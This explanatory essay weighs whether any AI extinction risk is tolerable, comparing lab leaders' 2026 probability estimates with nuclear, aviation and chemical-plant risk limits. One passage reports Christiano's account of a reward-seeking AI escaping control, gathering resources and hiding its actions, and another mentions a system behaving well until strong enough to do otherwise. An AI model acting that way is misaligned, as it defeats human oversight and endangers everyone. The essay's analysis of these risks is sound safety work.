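# Whether any risk of human extinction from AI can be tolerated, and how a limit would be set

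## What it means to tolerate a risk of extinction

In safety regulation, tolerating a risk means allowing a dangerous activity even though some chance of harm remains. Regulators of aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power stations decide how much danger the public should have to accept, and operators must show that they stay within that limit. Some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say that a future system could escape human control and kill everyone. If the chance of that is above zero, anyone who continues building is taking the risk on behalf of the whole world. This raises the questions of whether the practice of tolerating risk can extend to human extinction at any level of probability, and how that level would be set.

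### The vocabulary of risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from a British argument about nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the national safety regulator publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public could tolerate. The Health and Safety Executive did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. The document defines risk as a chance combined with its consequences, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a sprained ankle is a different risk from a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.

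*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. Every product carries some, according to *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Anyone who calls a system safe in this sense has therefore assumed a limit on tolerable risk, even if they don't state it.

A *tolerable* risk, for the Health and Safety Executive, is one that people live with for the sake of some benefit, trusting that someone controls it properly, and that they keep under review and reduce further where they can. A *negligible* risk is one they ignore. Lightning gives each person about a one-in-ten-million chance of death per year, and hardly anyone plans a day around it. (The agency keeps a third word, "acceptable", for risks that people will take more or less as they are. ISO/IEC makes "acceptable"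 and "tolerable" synonyms, which causes some confusion.)

The British agency applies three tests. It refuses a risk outright if the risk is too great or the outcome too "unacceptable". It requires no further reduction if the risk is already tiny. In between, it requires the operator to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As worded, the first test seems to let a regulator reject an activity solely because the possible outcome is so bad, however unlikely it is.

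Regulators also count risk in two ways. *Individual risk* is the yearly chance that an activity kills a given person. The Health and Safety Executive put it at about 1 in 100 for someone who goes rock climbing alone for five hours every weekend, and 1 in a million for a gas fire or explosion at home. *Societal risk* is the yearly chance that one event kills many people together. Suppose that, in a world of eight billion people, one technology kills people singly and gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it each year, so that about 8,000 people die annually. A second technology does no harm in almost every year, but has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everybody at once. Individual risk and the average number of deaths per year are the same for both technologies, so regulators need a measure of societal risk to distinguish them.

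The AI hazard at issue is *catastrophic misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend, with consequences up to human extinction. It differs from misuse, in which people use AI as a weapon, though Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* counts both as routes to catastrophe. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026), who once led OpenAI's research on alignment (giving AI systems the aims their makers intend), describes how misalignment might lead to catastrophe. He starts from reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. An agent that has learned to seek reward could find that escaping control, gathering resources and hiding what it has done all help. He expects the danger to become much worse once AI systems can do AI research unaided, because each generation can then help build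 a better one. Six months of that could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade did. The result would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently unless alignment methods improve.

### The statements of September 2026

These worries reached a mass audience in the second week of September 2026. On Sunday the 6th, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reported that he said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had "shared safety bars". Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks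 containment*.

The reply that caused the most alarm came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. GDN Online reported that he also called the risk from existing models low and had not explained how extinction would happen.

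On the 9th, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, and its Safety and Security Committee. In his statement, he put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thinks most people could die after such a loss of control. This is a broader event than Hubinger's, so their estimates are for different risks.

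Industrial limits are usually set per year. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 95 per year. For each person alive, that is roughly the solo rock climber's risk, and about six times the yearly chance of death from all causes that the Health and Safety Executive gave for a British man of forty. The even spread is a simplification, because Hubinger's caveat about existing models puts most of the danger in later years. Christiano's figures imply a risk that rises over a much shorter period, from 4% in the first year to nearly 6% in each of the next two.

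### Three questions that people run together

The public debate that followed mixed the questions of whether any limit above zero is permissible, what that limit should be, and who may set it.

Permissibility is the moral question of whether anyone may ever impose a chance, however small, of killing everybody. The commentator Newport titled a response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which reads as a verdict on that question and mentions no probability. A person who thinks it impermissible to impose a 10% risk may think a one-in-a-billion risk equally impermissible.

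Other reactions focused on the size of the risk. Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing such odds before take-off. The comparison is fair, but it does little to show where a limit belongs. Someone who rejects one in ten might accept one in a thousand, or only one in a hundred million, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed, or nothing above zero. Christiano writes twice of reducing the risk "to an acceptable level" but never says what that level is. The September figures are so high that people with very different limits could all condemn them.

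Who has the authority to set a limit is also a separate question. Someone could think that one in a hundred million is a sound limit and still deny that a company may adopt it for eight billion people who never agreed to it. A parliament with the right to decide could also choose a reckless limit. The Health and Safety Executive held that the people who bear a risk should make the final judgment about whether it is tolerable, with experts advising them. In a talk on OpenAI's forum, the company's chief futurist similarly said that some questions about what is safe come down to negotiation with society over what risk is acceptable. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose a restraint that no single company felt able to adopt safely. Wanting outside limits does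 not settle which outsiders should set them or how strict they should be.

### What the estimates are worth

Hubinger and Christiano are among many people with a published "p(doom)", the field's shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The table lists their figures alongside others reported by Axios and in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), and *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026).

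| Who | Chance | Of what | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation | 4%; 15% | irreversible loss of control | one year; three years | Christiano |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | human extinction | no date given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date given | Axios |
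| Eliezer Yudkowsky, author | above 95% | "p(doom)" | no date given | Shendruk |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "p(doom)" | no date given | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | effectively zero | "p(doom)" | no date given | Field |
| AI forecasting systems | below 0.5%; below 5% | AI kills about a billion people | 2030; 2050 | Harford |

The middle columns show why the estimates are hard to compare. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom", as Axios pointed out, and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Many give no date. Estimates also change when others report them. Shendruk gave Hubinger's horizon as 2030, but Hubinger had written "within the next decade". Mixed definitions widen the spread of estimates, but they can hardly explain why it runs from almost zero to almost certain.

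Some of that gap is a disagreement about what AI systems will be like. Field emailed a survey to about 1,090 researchers and engineers, asking how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew certain ideas, and received 111 responses. The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in one see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and they think talk of catastrophe is overstated. Respondents in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Those in the tool cluster knew less about AI safety research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

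Field suggests that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity with the research than to disagreement with it. The data support this only weakly. Knowing one core idea had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Worried people may also be more likely to read the research, so worry could explain the familiarity. Safety researchers made up about a tenth of the sample, and most of them came through the same fellowship programme that supported the survey. Reading a short passage on AI risk barely changed respondents' views. The survey measured agreement with statements and collected no probability estimates, so it can explain the kind of disagreement better than its size.

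The two clusters still matter when setting a limit. People who see AI as a tool could accept a very strict limit and believe that every existing system already meets it. Agreeing on a number would not settle the dispute about how hazardous AI is.

Critics object to quoting such figures. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, even though nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Harford recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which is to define the event, set a deadline and wait to see who was right. This remedy doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive afterward to check the forecasts.

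The forecasters mostly agree with their critics that these probabilities are personal judgments. Axios reported Hinton as saying that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. Christiano presents his numbers as a way of stating subjective beliefs and says he has no model that would make them precise or stable. Such estimates cannot show that a system meets a limit, just as a chief engineer's gut feeling could not certify an aircraft. The public can still learn from them how worried an informed person is, and Gold grants that they help people compare and revise their beliefs.

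But the criticism doesn't show that the risk is small. If the 10% figure has no solid support, the true chance is unknown, and that is an awkward basis for going ahead. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he does not know how worried to be, but wants more people to think seriously about the question because the stakes are so high. He says that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save, on average, more than eight million lives.

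### Extinction and disasters that people survive

Gowers uses the term "x-risk" only for extinction, which is useful for setting limits. The worst event in the forecasts that Harford describes is the loss of 10% of the world's population, around 800 million people. No event in history has killed so many people, but nine in ten would survive, so it would fall outside Gowers's definition.

Industrial risks fall unevenly. The Health and Safety Executive gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people who live nearby while others further away share the benefits. Societies reduce that unfairness partly through courts and insurance, which can compensate survivors, and the prospect of having to pay gives operators a reason to take care. Extinction would leave no claimants, courts or companies to sue, so a limit on extinction risk can only protect people beforehand.

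If a limit on extinction risk proves too lax and humanity dies out, nobody will be left to revise it. Regulators correct other limits by counting accidents and tightening the rules, and the agency includes review in its definition of a tolerable risk. Even severe accidents leave people who can learn from them. In 1963 water overtopped a dam in northern Italy and killed more than 2,000 people, which the agency considers the worst post-war accident in Western Europe, and engineers elsewhere could study what had gone wrong.

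Harford sees an advantage in forecasting smaller losses as well as the greatest ones, because people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger risks. This works to the extent that small and large failures share causes. A misaligned system that behaved well until it was strong enough to do otherwise would leave few small failures to observe.

The permanent loss of control that Christiano fears falls between extinction and a recoverable disaster. People might survive it, at least for a time, but they could not undo it. A limit on extinction alone would leave it out, while a limit on "catastrophe" in general would group it with disasters from which the world can recover.

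## How dangerous industries set their limits

Most numerical limits on industrial risk date from the 1960s to the 1980s, when British and American regulators had to decide how safe nuclear reactors, chemical plants and new aircraft should be. Some limits came from accident records and simple arithmetic, while others came from a political decision about a single site or from a round number that seemed small enough. Anyone who applies one of these limits to a new hazard also adopts the assumptions behind it.

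### Reasonable practicability

The British duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) takes its meaning from a coal mining case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board* (1949). According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a roadway in the mine. The judges weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if it proves a "gross disproportion" between the two, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

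Under the *Edwards* test, a company must keep spending on safety well past the point where the next £1 buys less than £1 of benefit, which is where an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let it stop. If the company wants to stop, it bears the burden of proof.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the agency's three tests for nuclear power to all workplace hazards. It calls the three resulting regions *unacceptable*, *tolerable* and *broadly acceptable*. HSE may allow an activity in the unacceptable region for exceptional reasons. In the tolerable region, the operator must assess the risk from the best available evidence and keep it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

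For the individual risk of death, HSE suggests these boundaries:

| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million per year | 1 in a million per year |

British nuclear regulators use the same two figures for the public, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a study of how AI companies might use such limits.

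HSE set the boundaries by judgment rather than calculation. Risktec, a safety consultancy, explains that HSE chose 1 in 1,000 for workers because it roughly matched the risk that high-risk groups already ran. HSE made the limit ten times stricter for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. It justified one in a million as tiny compared with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime.

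Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls its risk limits guidelines, and they rarely constrain firms. In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related trades, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. Most firms find it harder to meet their duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and to follow established good practice, which HSE treats as a minimum whatever the estimated risk.

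Public concern can also lead to stricter controls than the measured risk alone would justify. After four young people died while canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license adventure centres. The recorded risk of death was low, but respondents to the public consultation favoured licensing, and HSE took this as a sign that people expect a very high standard of care from those who look after the young.

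HSE combines a ceiling with a cost test because each has a weakness when used alone. A ceiling protects individuals from bearing an extreme risk for other people's benefit, but it can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. A cost test allows any level of risk if the benefits are large enough. The 2001 document also confirms that consequences alone can rule out a hazard, but gives no number for how extreme they must be.

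### What a company must spend

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example of how much a company should spend to eliminate the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant. The explosion could kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Engineers put the chance at 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years.

The calculation needs a price for a death avoided. Economists call it the *value of a statistical life*, and British officials call it the value of preventing a fatality. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay £10 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £1 million to avoid one expected death. HSE's figure for 2003 was £1,336,800.

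| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over the plant's life | 20 × 1/100,000 × 25 | 0.005 |
| Value of avoiding those deaths | 0.005 × £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Value of avoiding the injuries | same method, lower values | £2,599 |
| Total benefit | £6,684 + £2,599 | £9,283 |
| Spending limit with a disproportion factor of 10 | £9,283 × 10 | about £93,000 |

The *disproportion factor* measures how strongly the *Edwards* judgment favours safety over cost. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely, and a company that uses a smaller one must justify it. If changing the process would remove the danger for £60,000, the company should do it, even though the cost is more than six times the calculated benefit. If the change cost £500,000, the company would have a good case for refusing.

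The sum of £93,000 is small for an accident that could kill 20 people because the accident is judged so unlikely. The sum depends on that estimate, and would be £9.3 million if the true chance were 1 in 1,000. HSE warns that inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it treats the method as a rough screening tool. A company may not use it to justify an intolerable risk, or to depart from good practice without an alternative that is at least as effective. The method remains in use. UKOPA, the trade body for British pipeline operators, updated the values and examples in its guide, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP*, in January 2026.

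### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation's figure of one in a billion per flight-hour has a clearer derivation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the history in its current circular on the subject, AC 25.1309-1B, titled *System Design and Analysis* (2024). British officials worked the number out when they certified Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in three steps:

1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours.
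2. They estimated that failures in the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these accidents. Such failures should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours.
3. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which they found impractical. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred failure conditions that could lead to catastrophe, and gave each an equal share of the total.

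$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight-hour}$$

A *failure condition* is a dangerous state caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. It counts as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less severe conditions have looser limits. The FAA allows conditions that might kill or seriously injure a few people to occur about once in 10 million flight-hours, and those that might cause distress or minor injury about once in 100,000.

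The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, although people often quote it as the risk of a crash. Over 100 million flight hours, one failure condition that just meets the limit would cause 0.1 accidents on average, and a hundred such conditions would cause ten. At the overall accident rate that the Concorde officials assumed, there would be a hundred severe accidents from all causes over the same hours. The FAA states that the values are not its accident-rate goals or expectations.

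An aircraft manufacturer cannot comply just by calculating that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below one in a billion. The FAA's basic rule is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, regardless of its probability. The calculation is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. The FAA leaves human error out of the calculation because it does not think anyone can yet assign reliable probabilities to pilots' mistakes.

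The derivation rests on the assumption that the accident rate of the day was a reasonable benchmark. When the FAA adopted numerical values in 1982, it mainly wanted to stop the growing number of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely. The assumed figure of one hundred failure conditions could be far off. The FAA has nevertheless kept the values because aircraft designed under them and their accompanying rules have proved acceptably safe in service, which supports the limit better than the original arithmetic does.

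### Nuclear goals

Nuclear regulators had much less experience to start from. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how early regulators imagined severe accidents and required reactor designs to cope with them. Nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of a commercial reactor until 1975. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought calls for the NRC to explain how safe a reactor ought to be.

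Its answer, in 1986, began with two goals in words. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. The NRC then gave two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
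- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

For scale, HSE's 2001 figures for Britain put the yearly risk of accidental death at about 1 in 4,000 and of death from cancer at about 1 in 390. 0.1% of these risks is about 1 in 4 million and 1 in 390,000 per year. The NRC chose 0.1% so that people near a plant would have no special cause for concern, but added that a risk above that share would not necessarily be significant.

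The chance that a reactor accident will kill someone living nearby is hard to calculate, because it depends on the damage to the reactor, the building around it and the spread of radiation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore uses simpler targets for what happens inside the plant. The best known is that each reactor should suffer severe core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

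In 1980, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed this figure, 1 in 10,000, as a goal for large-scale fuel melting. The NRC left a core-melt target out of its 1986 policy, then endorsed the figure again in 1990 as a useful benchmark for meeting the broader goals. People often describe the figure as derived from the health objectives, which simplifies this history.

The 1986 policy suggested that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. NRC staff then spent years trying to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the NRC let them stop. The staff relied instead on the core damage figure and a second target, that the containment building should fail in no more than one in ten cases of core damage. Together these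 imply a maximum chance of about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year that the core is damaged and the containment fails.

The NRC insists that its safety goals are not limits. In 1990 it judged risk estimates too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. A plant gets its licence by complying with detailed regulations, and the NRC uses the goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough. Koessler and colleagues contrast this indirect use with the more common practice in other industries, where companies compare a risk estimate directly with a limit before they go ahead.

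On 25 March 2026, the NRC unveiled a new licensing framework that gives risk calculations a larger role. NEI Magazine (2026) reported that it covers any type of reactor and lets designers use risk analyses to work out their safety requirements. The final version also changed an earlier proposal on health objectives, according to ANS's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

### Accidents that kill many people

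Regulators set limits on societal risk using an *F-N curve*, a graph that plots the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people and a 1-in-100,000 chance of one that kills 100. The curve is slightly above 1 in 1,000 at 10 deaths, because both accidents kill at least 10 people, and falls to 1 in 100,000 at 100 deaths. A regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and the plant's curve must stay below it.

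Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was only just tolerable. HSE turned that decision into a criterion for other major sites, but warned that it might not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

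To extend the limit to larger accidents, a regulator has to choose how steeply it should fall. On a graph with both axes in powers of ten, a slope of −1 means that ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. A slope of −2 means that they must be a hundred times less likely, and Dutch authorities have used this steeper slope for hazardous plants. Starting from HSE's point, the two slopes give very different limits:

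| Deaths, at least | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 per year | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 per year | 1 in 500,000 per year |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 per year | 1 in 50 million per year |

With a slope of −1, a death counts the same however many other people die in the same accident. The steeper slope adds *risk aversion*, a preference for many small accidents over one large accident with the same expected number of deaths. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed a mild form, with a coefficient of 1.2, to give operators an incentive to reduce the potential for catastrophe. If the number of deaths in an accident is raised to that power, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as about 250 accidents that kill one person each.

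Such a preference has practical reasons. A large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community, harms that a count of deaths leaves out. It can also turn the public against an industry. The NRC argued for preventing severe core damage even where few people would die, partly because such accidents "erode public confidence" and make the industry's future less predictable.

But a victim of a large accident loses no more than a victim of a small one. The extra money a regulator makes companies spend on preventing rare disasters might have saved more lives if spent on preventing ordinary accidents. Some engineers who proposed early nuclear limits preferred a slope of −1 for this kind of reason. General Atomics, a reactor company, used that slope in its proposed limit on property damage and considered equal treatment of risk appropriate for commercial practice. So the choice of slope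 is partly a moral judgment, and it matters more as the number of deaths grows.

### Three ways to choose a number

Regulators set the limits described so far by looking at the risks that society already accepts, copying a figure from another activity, or comparing costs with benefits. They often combined these methods.

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, set out the first method, *revealed preference*, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He reasoned that society reaches a rough balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident statistics show what risks people find acceptable. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about a thousand times greater than those that others impose on them, and that the risk they accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit. In 1981 he applied similar reasoning to nuclear power and proposed an upper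 bound of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, which he took to be the risk people normally accept in routine living.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues challenged the idea in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses to judge the risks and benefits of thirty activities and technologies. The participants thought many of the existing risks were too high. The group was small and unrepresentative, but the result exposes a weakness in Starr's inference. People may live with a risk because they do not know about it, cannot afford to avoid it or had no say in it.

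The Canvey Island criterion has a similar weakness. Ministers were judging existing installations, which would have been costly to close. Their decision shows how much risk a government would tolerate from existing installations, which may be more than it would allow from new ones. HSE applies a stricter limit to new housing near chemical plants than its general limit for the public. It advises against most such housing if residents would face a risk of death above 1 in 100,000 per year, a tenth of the general limit, because refusing permission for new houses costs relatively little.

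Copying a figure from another activity saves work and makes limits consistent. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee used coal as a benchmark for nuclear power. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, and proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output. The comparison makes sense because both plants produce electricity, but it does little to show whether the deaths from coal were acceptable. A limit can also spread far beyond its original use. Risktec reports that hazardous industries internationally now use HSE's individual limits, including the figure of 1 in 1,000, which originally described the risk in dangerous jobs.

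The inputs to cost-benefit analysis also often come from elsewhere, though the method seems more principled because it compares the value of reducing a risk with the cost. HSE took its value for preventing a death from the appraisal of road schemes, then doubled it for cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid dying that way. The method also gives more weight to whatever analysts can price. In 1986 the NRC's advisory committee worried that cost-benefit analysis might become the main factor in safety decisions rather than only one part of a wider judgment.

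In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and colleagues made a broader objection. They argued that people choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, rather than accepting risks in isolation. A risk of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable if every alternative is worse, and unacceptable if a safer option costs almost nothing. On this view, no single number can be the right limit for every technology. A regulator can still use a fixed ceiling to protect individuals, but it has to justify the level on other grounds.

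### What makes the limits workable

All these methods grew up around hazards that share several features, and the limits work less well without them.

Accidents in these industries cause bounded harm. An accident at Canvey Island would have killed people around the site, and the NRC measures the risk to individuals within one mile or ten miles of a plant. The value of a statistical life also assumes bounded harm. It is calculated from small payments for small changes in risk, made by people who expect the world around them to continue, and it was never meant to price the loss of everyone.

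These limits apply to activities that happen many times. The company in HSE's example will almost certainly see no deaths in 25 years, but if there is an accident, perhaps 20 people will die. The average of 0.005 deaths is a sensible guide because a country has many such plants, and if all of them follow the rule, fewer people die overall. Repetition also lets regulators check their estimates. Airlines accumulate millions of flight-hours quickly, so a serious error in the assumed accident rate would show up. Reactors provide slower feedback. In 1981 an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, supported a core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year because, with the expected number of reactors, it would mean an accident as serious as Three Mile Island about once in several decades.

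Regulators can learn from failures, as the NRC did from Three Mile Island. When a new kind of aircraft equipment lacks adequate data, the FAA asks manufacturers to build in extra caution, which they may relax once the equipment has a record in service. Some dangers do not produce useful statistics. The NRC's 1983 safety goals set a numerical limit on accidents but left out sabotage, because the agency had no basis for measuring that risk and relied on other measures to keep it very low.

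Regulators can estimate the benefits of a dangerous industry because people already enjoy them. HSE lists jobs, cheaper production, convenience, and supplies of electricity, food and water among the reasons people tolerate industrial risks. Electricity kills some people every year, but it also saves many lives by lighting homes and powering medical equipment. Regulators can also compare a power station with other ways to supply the same electricity.

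Finally, someone other than the operator enforces the limit. Starr argued in 1981 that a nuclear company might take stricter precautions to protect its investment than public safety requires, since an accident that hurts nobody outside can still ruin the plant. But he thought a company had less reason to pay for a containment building, which protects the public but not the reactor. He wanted the NRC to set requirements for such protections and to check that companies followed good engineering practice. British law goes further by making a company's ability to pay irrelevant to whether a precaution is reasonably practicable.

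An outside regulator can also reconsider how much protection to require. In 2026 the NRC proposed revising its radiation standards in response to a presidential order. The proposal would remove the American requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", which is similar to ALARP, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation 'as low as is reasonably achievable'*. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, said the agency was making the rules clearer without lowering the safety standard. The agency published its reasons and invited public comment.

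## What the industrial limits imply when everyone could die

Regulators wrote their limits for accidents that leave most people alive. Extending those limits to human extinction takes only simple arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. It can be as loose as 1 in 10,000 per year or far stricter than 1 in a trillion.

### The limit for one person

If an event kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. HSE's boundaries for members of the public therefore apply unchanged. An extinction risk above 1 in 10,000 per year would be unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million per year would be broadly acceptable.

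These boundaries can only be a minimum standard, because they don't account for how many people could die at once. HSE notes that an activity may pose a low average risk to each person and still be unacceptable once the risks are added up across the population.

HSE treats a 1 in a million risk of death as very low because it is a ten-thousandth of the background risk. That reasoning fails for extinction because humanity's background risk from natural causes is much lower, probably below 1 in 870,000 per year. An extra 1 in a million could roughly double it. A ten-thousandth of that background risk would be at most about 1 in 9 billion per year.

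### Stretching the curve to eight billion deaths

HSE's societal criterion, 1 in 5,000 per year for an accident that kills 50 or more people, gives a far stricter answer. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn, treated this as one point on an F-N line with a slope of −1. For an accident that kills N or more people, the limit is

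$$F(N) = \frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \left(\frac{50}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where *a* is the steepness of the line. Setting N to eight billion gives these limits:

| Steepness | Where it comes from | Limit on extinction per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HSE's guidance | 1 in 800 billion |
| 1.2 | the mild risk aversion proposed to the NRC in 1980 | about 1 in 35 trillion |
| 2 | Dutch practice for hazardous plants | about 1 in 130 billion billion |

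With a steepness of 1, the limit always allows an average of 0.01 deaths per year, or one per century. HSE applies the criterion to a single "major industrial activity", such as a company's chemical works in one location or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Extending it to AI therefore gives the whole world's AI the same allowance as one chemical works. If a regulator instead allowed AI as much risk as 100,000 such sites combined, the average would rise to 1,000 deaths per year and the limit would loosen to 1 in 8 million. The curve gives the regulator no basis for choosing between one site and 100,000.

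Extrapolating the limit this far is another problem. HSE's starting point of 50 deaths came from one cluster of installations at Canvey Island, and eight billion deaths is 160 million times as many. Over that range, a small disagreement about the slope has a large effect on the limit. Raising the steepness from 1 to 1.2 makes the limit 2.5 times stricter at 5,000 deaths and 44 times stricter at eight billion.

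HSE did not treat even the ordinary part of the curve as a firm rule. In the withdrawn guidance, it called the top region for societal risk "uncomfortably high" but said its policy was not to enforce reductions on societal grounds alone. It also noted that researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra weight in the calculation, and told inspectors to use the average number of deaths instead.

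### Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, proposed a limit specifically for extinction in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk should be "comparable or better than the background risk that we face from asteroids". He thought humanity would accept a risk close to 1 in 100 million per year as reasonable.

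Russell has also used nuclear power to argue for the figure. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, quotes him as saying that if people accept a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Koch, in *Germansplaining*, reports that at a conference in Munich Russell started from a meltdown risk of 1 in a million and still arrived at 1 in 100 million.

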